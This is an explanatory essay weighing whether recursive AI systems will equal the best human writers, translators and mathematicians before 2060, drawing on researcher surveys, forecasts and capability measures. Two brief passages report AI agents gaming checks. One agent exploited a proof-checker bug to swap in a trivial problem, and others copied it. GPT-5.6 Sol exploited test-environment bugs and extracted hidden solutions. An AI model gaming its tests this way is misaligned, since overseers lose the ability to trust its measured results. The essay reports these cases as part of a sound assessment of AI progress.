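# Could recursive AI systems match the best human writers, translators and thinkers before 2060?

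## What the question asks and how it could be tested

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people know them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems now write stories and essays, translate books, prove theorems and do part of the research used to build their successors. Researchers disagree about whether they will ever do these things as well as the best people. The question is whether recursive AI systems will produce intellectual work at top human level before 2060.

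Intellectual work means a finished product of thought judged by its quality, such as a novel, a translation, a proof or an essay. Top human level is the quality that only the few best people in a field reach. A recursive AI system is one whose output becomes its own later input, whether within one task, as training data, or through research on its successor. These definitions do not consider how a system produces the work or whether it understands what it has written. Work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the mental range of a person, often takes the same approach. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of measures, emphasizes what a system can do rather than the process behind it.

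### Kind, height and date

The forecast depends on the kind of work, the standard AI must meet and the date. Two people can seem to disagree about it when they are only assuming different kinds of work, standards or dates.

Height is the easiest to make exact. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes, and its rungs are percentiles of skilled adults. It helps to turn the percentiles into heads. Suppose that 100,000 people practise some craft with skill:

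| Bar | Share of skilled adults equalled or beaten | People still above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% | 50,000 |
| Expert | 90% | 10,000 |
| Virtuoso | 99% | 1,000 |
| Top human level | nearly all | a handful |
| Superhuman | all | none |

The fourth row, which is not on the ladder, is the one that matters here, because people who ask whether AI will equal the best novelists don't mean the thousandth-best.

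Other definitions set the bar even lower, or far higher. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0% to 100% against a well-educated adult, so a system could score 100% and still fall short of the best people in every field. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Their "superintelligence" must beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. Top human level falls between the two, in a wide range that they deliberately leave undivided. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing efforts to track AI lack robust comparisons with human performance, so many claims about what level AI has reached are not based on measurements of people.

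The standard set by "the best humans" also moves, because people with better tools do better work. Genewein and colleagues point this out, and propose freezing the human side's technology at 2010. Without some such limit, people could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. The same remedy suits this question, where the fair comparison is with the best people working without AI. Otherwise, a writer who uses a language model would raise the standard that the model has to meet.

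How many kinds of work a system does well (its breadth) is easy to confuse with how well it does any one of them (its height). Suppose leading mathematicians would be glad to have written a system's proofs, but an editor would reject its essays as dull. The system is at top human level in mathematics but may not reach the level of a typical professional in essays. Averaging the two and calling it "almost as good as the best humans" would be wrong about both. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a real case of height without breadth, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives it as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". So a forecaster who says "within ten years" with proofs in mind and one who says "never" with novels in mind may both be right.

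The year 2060 is a natural cutoff because, in surveys up to 2022, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about then. Those surveys, by the research group AI Impacts, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI requires far more breadth than matching the best writers, translators and thinkers, and its cost condition has nothing to do with literature. A system might write a great novel while still being too expensive or too clumsy to replace a plumber.

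### How a language model is made

Developers build these systems in stages, and the arguments about their limits turn on what each stage rewards.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large body of mostly human writing and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. But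 the target is always what somebody wrote, so a clumsy sentence in the data counts as the right answer just as a fine one does.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used it in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to reproduce the passages from their descriptions, which moved each copy's writing towards that author's prose.

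In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of matching a fixed target. Something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the score comes from. Some tasks have a verifier, a procedure that reliably tells whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or a test that runs a piece of code. Essays have no verifier, so developers use a reward model instead. They collect human choices between pairs of outputs, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as scores. Training with a verifier can lead a model to solutions that no person has written down. With a reward model, the training target is an estimate of what certain people liked. Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step, but Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages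 of training, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more.

Pessimists about AI writing usually hold that some part of this recipe has a ceiling, a level of quality it cannot pass however much computing power or data it gets. This is a stronger claim than saying progress will be slow, and it needs different evidence. Bad writing from this year's model is not evidence of a ceiling if next year's model, built by the same method at a larger scale, writes better.

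### Three senses of "recursive"

The simplest form of recursion is revision, in which a system writes a draft, identifies its faults and writes another. This doesn't change the system's parameters, so anything it learns from revising is lost by the next task unless somebody saves it. Revision can help only to the extent that the system can tell a better draft from a worse one.

A developer can also train a model on model output. Genewein and colleagues compare the promising version of this to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. AlphaZero's network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves immediately. The search made it possible for the network to keep improving. Without such a step, training each model on the previous one's raw text risks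 model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive rounds.

The most ambitious sense is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Each round produces a better design, training method or chip for the next. Weak versions already exist in automated searches for network designs and in AI-assisted hardware design. Because this process creates a successor with new abilities, it could in principle remove a limit that the other two forms would reach. However, it has to wait for experiments and factories, unlike a system that redrafts a chapter.

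Genewein and colleagues classify recursion differently, by whether the improvement is carried by code and designs, reusable data, or division of labour among many agents. Their scheme counts both a saved draft and a training set of model-written text as data. Separating the two is more useful for a forecast about novels and proofs, because a novelist's editor can see a revision improve a page, whereas the effect of training data appears only in the next model. The forms also feed one another. For example, a system can revise a proof until it is right, and a developer can train the next model on the finished version. The word "recursive" in the question does not imply that any of these loops performs well, so the performance of each has to be measured.

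### Blind comparison and the odds ratio

In a blind comparison, judges choose between two works without being told who or what made them. Most of the numbers about AI prose come from such tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing write passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors, and had AI models do the same. The MFA writers then judged pairs of passages, never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers.

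Studies like this one often report an odds ratio: the odds that judges choose the AI text divided by the odds that they choose the human text. Above 1 it favours the AI. For the writing quality of the fine-tuned models, as the MFA readers saw it, the figure was 1.87. The tempting way to read it is as simple odds, 1.87 wins for the AI to every 1 for the human. Then the AI's share of wins is

1.87 / (1.87 + 1) = 0.65,

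or 65%. But the study's own fitted probability is 58%. The difference is a matter of bookkeeping. The statistical model enters every judgement twice, once for the AI passage and once for the human one, and compares the two entries. If the AI wins a share p of the choices, its entry has odds of p/(1 − p), the human entry has odds of (1 − p)/p, and dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)]².

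So one has to take the square root first. The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, and 1.37/2.37 is 0.58. The MFA readers made 270 of these judgements, and a split of about 156 to 114 produces the published ratio. The correction grows with the effect. Among general readers the odds ratio was 5.42, which converts to 70%, not the 84% one would get without taking the square root. The MFA readers' result is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval around 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% of choices to about 63%.

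Even a clear win in such a test leaves much unsettled. A 450-word passage can show a voice, but not whether a plot holds together over 300 pages. On quality, the models competed against gifted younger writers paid $75 a passage to imitate the celebrated authors, not against those authors themselves, so beating them still falls some way short of matching the best human writers. The choice of judges can also reverse the result. When the models worked from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages (an odds ratio of 0.13), while general readers leaned towards the AI ones (1.82). The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.08 for the prompted texts and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones.

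Blind evaluation keeps out prejudice, which is useful when the question is quality, but it can't show whether readers would have the same preference if they knew a text's origin. Chakrabarty and colleagues had no condition in which readers knew this, so they leave that question open. For a memoir, it isn't clear that the preference should stay the same, since readers value a memoir partly because somebody lived it.

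### Other tests

Expert review lets judges read a whole work and give reasons, as a journal's referees or a publisher's editor do. It is slow and seldom double-blind, and it works only while the reviewers can follow the work. Genewein and colleagues expect this to become a real obstacle beyond human level, where people can no longer judge output as fast as training and testing require. A milder form of the problem already exists at top human level, because few people can judge whether a proof or a translation is among the best of its day, and those who can have little time for reviewing.

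Formal checking avoids the shortage of judges. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms every step. This shows that the conclusion follows, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Checkers can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents worked on hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though several agents denounced it.

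One advantage of prizes is that they reward complete works in open competition. However, a jury picks the best of one year's entries, usually sees the author's name, and may have rules that exclude machine-written work. Some good writers also never win a major prize. Literature PhD students chose the 50 authors for the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and by the study's count only 34 had won one. A system could therefore write as well as the other 16 without winning one.

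The oldest test is whether people still read a work after the fashion that produced it has passed. This comes closest to what "great" means in the arts, and Genewein and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden, note that people sometimes recognize the value of a creative work only in retrospect. In science there may be a way to avoid the wait. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could arrive at general relativity, a theory whose value is already established. A new novel has no established verdict to check against, so if a system finished one in 2055, we couldn't know until 2105 whether people still read it after fifty years.

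## Dated forecasts from 2016 to 2026

Most dated forecasts of human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers. Over ten years, their headline date has moved from about 2060 to the early 2040s. The newer date is well before 2060, but none of the surveys had a direct question about the best novelists, translators or philosophers, and small changes in the wording of the questions moved the answers by decades.

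### Surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 replied. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Opinions varied widely, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America.

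In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues analysed forecasts from 296 authors from the same two conferences, who were asked a similar question, mostly in the autumn of 2019. The target was easier this time. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they didn't have to be cheaper. The forecasts still gave an even chance of this by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers by their own method, they got 2058, so the forecast for the easier target was slightly later than the one for the harder target. Researchers may have grown less hopeful between the surveys, or they may have been answering a vaguer question about human-level AI in general, whatever definition they were given.

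A little evidence supports the first explanation. Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition, and the forecast of the 49 people whose answers they could match moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, though, the shift is not statistically significant.

A 2022 repeat of the 2016 survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060. In autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 result. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A further AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, put it at 2042.

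| Survey | Answers on HLMI | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines could do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060 (lower bar) | – |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

It is unclear how these dates relate to the level of the best humans. "Better than human workers" does not specify which workers. On a strict reading, HLMI would have to write better than the best living novelist, but on a loose reading it would only have to beat a typical professional. The 2019 definition sets the standard at the median, so a machine could meet it while half of all paid translators still did better work. Literature could also fall entirely within the 10% of tasks that the machine is allowed to fail.

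### From many answers to one date

Each respondent gives three probabilities, each with a time span, such as 10% within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. To get a single date from hundreds of respondents, an analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

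The usual curve is the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. One number sets its shape and another, its scale, stretches it over time. A program picks the pair that minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100%, it can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks AI may never reach the milestone.

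For the second step, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to the event happening within t years, the group's chance is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everybody's shape numbers and the median of everybody's scale numbers, and drew one curve from those two medians. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers.

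The two methods can give very different results. Suppose three people reach an even chance at 10, 40 and 50 years, and each person's probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), a simple member of the gamma family in which m is that person's halfway year. At 26 years, their probabilities are about 84%, 36% and 30%, which average 50%, so the averaging method gives 26 years. The median method gives 40. If the third person says 1,000 years instead of 50, the averaging method gives about 43 years, while the median method still gives 40.

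Grace and colleagues forecast a *New York Times* bestseller written by AI in 2049, while Zhang and colleagues give 2059 from the same 2016 survey. Both dates rest on answers from only 27 people and differ because of how those answers were combined. Averaging the respondents' curves gives 33 years from the survey, and using the median parameters of those curves gives about 43.

Zhang and colleagues' own date for the bestseller, 2034, comes from a 2019 survey of different people. They suggest that progress in language models between the surveys may account for the change. The wording also changed. In 2016 the novel or story had to be "good enough" to make the list, and it counted as soon as a well-funded laboratory could produce it within a year. In 2019 a novel actually had to reach the list. This harder test should have pushed the date later, which makes the move to 2034 more striking.

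Even so, the new date is weakly supported. Of the 35 people who answered in 2019, 17 estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance, and their answers ranged from 3 to 1,000. The other 18 gave probabilities for the next 1, 5 and 10 years. Their median for ten years was 20%, so for most of them the date of an even chance had to be extrapolated beyond the ten years they were asked about. When Zhang and colleagues tested the milestones one by one, the 25-year shift for the bestseller was not statistically significant.

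### Why wording moves the date by decades

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. Yet they have been more than sixty years apart in every AI Impacts survey that included both questions. In each of those surveys from 2022 onwards, 2060 falls between the two dates, so the results can be cited to support either a yes or a no for 2060, depending on which question is used.

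Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Some may also have taken the automation of a job to mean that employers would actually adopt the machines, although the instructions ruled this out.

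The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated the automation of four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" in the abstract. Many of the jobs they named were intellectual. Computing and mathematical work was the most common category with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Arts, entertainment and media had 39.

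The wording about tasks fits the 2060 question better, because writing a novel is a task, while being a novelist also involves dealing with editors, giving readings and having a life to write about. But the respondents' choice of last jobs is still a reason for caution, because many AI researchers think of work like their own when they think concretely about what will resist automation longest.

A second effect depends on whether respondents have to give a year or a probability. Some name the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, while others are given a set of years and estimate the chance for each. Logically, both questions describe the same curve, but in 2023 the first group put HLMI 17 years away (2040) and the second put it 34 years away (2057). Nobody has established which question produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

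The effect also complicates the evidence that researchers became more sceptical between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people in both years. Among the 27 who named years, the median date for an even chance of HLMI changed little, from 2063 (47 years away) to 2059 (40 years away). Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The group's later overall date therefore comes mostly from the people who gave probabilities.

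### Milestones in translation, writing and mathematics

The surveys also include narrower milestones, several of them about intellectual work. The 2016 and 2023 columns below give the combined forecast of when each milestone becomes feasible. The 2019 column gives the median year for each milestone to be "achieved and made public", among the 17 to 22 people who named a year for it.

| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
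|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most texts as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | 2024 | by 2033 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2026 (school) | 2029 (college) | by 2033 (school) |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 2034 | by 2033 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | about 2032 | by 2033 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2039 | 2045 |
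| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | – | – | 2050 |

"By 2033" in the last column means only that the combined forecast was ten years or less. It doesn't show that respondents thought a milestone was still far off, because Grace and colleagues kept all the old milestones in the questionnaire, including any they themselves would have judged already met.

By January 2022, Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 milestones as met, both in games. They thought a model might already be able to write the school essay but knew of nobody who had tried that exact test. Ordinary use of chatbots has since made it hard to deny that AI systems can write the essay and translate as well as an amateur, at least in widely used languages. AI systems have also met the Putnam standard, decades ahead of the 2016 forecast. It is less clear whether they have met the theorem milestone.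 A system that proves some publishable results hasn't met it if mathematicians still choose the problems, because the milestone requires the system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself.

For the bestseller, the answer depends on the survey's wording. Under the 2016 wording, an unpublished manuscript could count if it were good enough, though nobody could prove that it was. Under the 2019 wording, the book needs a publisher, a marketing budget and buyers, and a famous name on the cover might help it more than better prose.

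Most of these milestones are well below top human level. The translation milestone compares the machine with someone who has never learned to translate, the essay milestone with a good pupil, and the Putnam milestone with the best of a group of students. Bestseller status depends on sales, which overlap only partly with literary quality, and a very good mathematician can prove a theorem fit for a top journal without being one of the best alive. Only solving an open problem clearly requires top human ability. The examples that Grace and colleagues gave include the Millennium Prize problems, which the strongest mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. The respondents gave an even chance of AI reaching this milestone by 2050, three years after their date for HLMI and ten years before the deadline here.

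The surveys estimate when AI will equal the best mathematicians, but they include no milestone for equalling the best translators or writers.

### Forecasts from 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions. The institute surveyed LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. AGI here means a system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition excludes physical jobs such as plumbing, so it fits intellectual work better than HLMI does. The standard corresponds to the "Expert" rung on the ladder in the first section, where 10,000 of 100,000 skilled people still exceed it.

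The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Supposing that it does, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's 2047. People often quote the second kind of figure alone, as if the panel thought AGI more likely than not by 2050. The 2050 date already assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or 40%. The other 40 points of the 80% fall between 2050 and 2100. If they were spread evenly over those fifty years, the decade to 2060 would add 8 points and bring the total to 48%. A curve that is steeper near its middle, as such curves usually are, would add somewhat more. The expert panel is then close to an even chance for 2060, on a definition that demands great breadth but stops short of the best.

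Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximate figure, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 70% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the panellists' own chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 56% and 30%, so the median is 30%. Other combinations could give a median above 40%. An exact figure would require multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

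The 80% is the experts' estimate of the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the chance that it will exist. A similar problem arose when the panel began. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first reported one result as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After a critic objected, it reworded the result to match the question, saying that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could give that answer while being nearly certain that the rapid scenario won't happen, if she thinks about a quarter of the panel will misjudge what happened.

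The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts that will be easier to check. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete with 80% success, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and expected the first model to reach eight hours in 2030.

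These two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. At that rate a model would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply from 2027, or they answered each question without checking it against the other. Superforecasters were closer to the trend, forecasting 3.5 hours by the end of December and eight hours in 2028. METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many panellists had probably answered without knowing its result.

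Individual forecasters differ far more than these medians suggest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when he compared views with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* traces much of their disagreement to whether large gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, will carry over into AI research and the wider economy.

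### The forecasters' record

Some of the early milestones can already be checked. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers that about 3.9 milestones should have been met by January 2022, with a plausible range of 1 to 7, and two had been. From the 2019 answers they expected 1.65, and one had been. Overall, the surveyed researchers may have been slightly too optimistic about the first few years, but they were not too pessimistic.

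Forecasts for individual milestones were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. Pluribus, a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents had given AI an even chance of doing so. They had also expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, by about 2020, but two years later no system had. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem was too hard or whether no large laboratory had put effort into it.

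The biggest miss was on Atari games. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on them in March 2020, more than 13 years before the late-2033 date that Zhang and colleagues gave as the 2016 forecast. Grace and colleagues had averaged the curves from the same survey and got 2025, so the size of the error depends heavily on how the forecast is calculated. The 2019 respondents did better with a forecast of 2024, but they made it only five or six months before the Agent57 result came out.

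Of the cases on record, the strategy game StarCraft comes closest to testing the difference between very good and best. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players by 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019, when it ranked in the top 0.15% on the European server, level with roughly a thousand people, but it didn't beat the very best players. A forecaster who had defined success as reaching the 99th percentile would have counted this as a clear success.

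The respondents' long-range answers are also inconsistent in ways that have nothing to do with how AI develops. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia put the automation of AI research 109 years away but the automation of all jobs, which include AI research, 104 years away. Few respondents were claiming precision at that distance. But the HLMI dates may have a similar weakness, because they came from other researchers in the same survey who answered in the same format and also had to look decades ahead.

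Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust. In the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. Forecasters who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to.

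## The case that AI will match the best humans before 2060

Some forecasters expect AI systems to outdo the best people at almost any work done on a computer within a few years. Others expect the same result after decades of slower progress. Both groups expect it before 2060, and the second could be right even if the first is wrong.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes literature in his case for fast progress. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write "extremely good novels", for example. It would also use a computer as a remote worker does, stay on one task for weeks, and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, which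 he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This falls slightly short of top human level. The word "most" means that a system could qualify even if it wrote dull novels, although his examples suggest that he didn't intend this. An extremely good novel also need not be among the best of its time. Another part of the definition is stricter and requires more skill than the most capable humans have in anything a person can do through a computer. Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and a month later Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that such models could be one to two years away.

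*Machines of Loving Grace* also lists factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Even a brilliant biologist, for example, has to wait for cells to grow. Most of these factors limit intellectual work less, because writing a proof or a novel doesn't require laboratory experiments or clinical trials. If Amodei is right about the value of intelligence, great novels should therefore be easier for AI to produce than the cures he mostly writes about. The main exception is feedback, since readers can take decades to decide which books are worth keeping.

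### The fast argument

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Both essays call for slowing down, but the September essay speaks of gaining perhaps "an extra year or two", which would hardly change the answer for a deadline 33 years away.

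OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company's claim of "strong progress" towards that goal. The target covers research on AI, so meeting it wouldn't show that a system could write a good essay on anything else.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes how AI that excels at programming might lead to AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. In its account, agents first surpass the best programmers, partly because programs are easy to test. These agents speed up AI research until AI systems can do it without people. Those systems then find the methods that earlier ones lacked. AI surpasses people at writing novels and doing philosophy near the end, as a by-product of very good AI research.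 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter TheZvi, puts actual progress several months ahead of this scenario and says that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year to full recursive self-improvement.

Put together, the fast argument has three premises:

- Measured capability rises steadily.
- AI does a growing share of AI research, which keeps the rise going or speeds it up.
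- General ability carries over to every kind of intellectual work, including kinds that nobody measures.

The premise about AI research mainly affects when AI would match the best humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", but progress could continue without it at the pace human researchers set. The premise about general ability affects whether AI would match them at all, because if that premise is false, even very fast progress in programming might never produce a great novel.

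### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence of a steady rise comes from METR's timed software tasks. Training a simple classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. Training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR then fits a curve for each model, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

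Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1 and h is 12 hours, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for five models:

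| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 5.6 months at the low end and 3.5 months at the high end. Growth is exponential either way, but the interval is too wide to show whether growth sped up in early 2026.

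Newer models' time horizons are even harder to measure. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. Its horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how the cheating is counted, and METR considers none of these values reliable.

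Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not show whether AI can match the best humans. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. The scale also measures the length of tasks rather than the quality of the work. Writing a novel takes more than 1,000 hours, for example, but most finished novels are not very good. Similarly, a model with a 1,000-hour horizon could finish very long jobs that an ordinary skilled programmer could also finish, and still be unable to do anything that requires one of the best programmers alive.

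AI also seems to do worse on real research than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete. OpenAI's internal figures partly support him. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours, which implies a horizon of a few hours. But the rate was 23% in March, so it had doubled in seven months. Naam responds that at a stricter standard of 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. His evidence counts more against the fast version's dates than against a match by 2060.

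### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index relies less on any one set of tasks. It combines scores from many benchmarks by giving each model a single number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so Epoch can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at about 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at about 167. Capability therefore rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

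Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it hasn't released. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. TheZvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures easily verified tasks.

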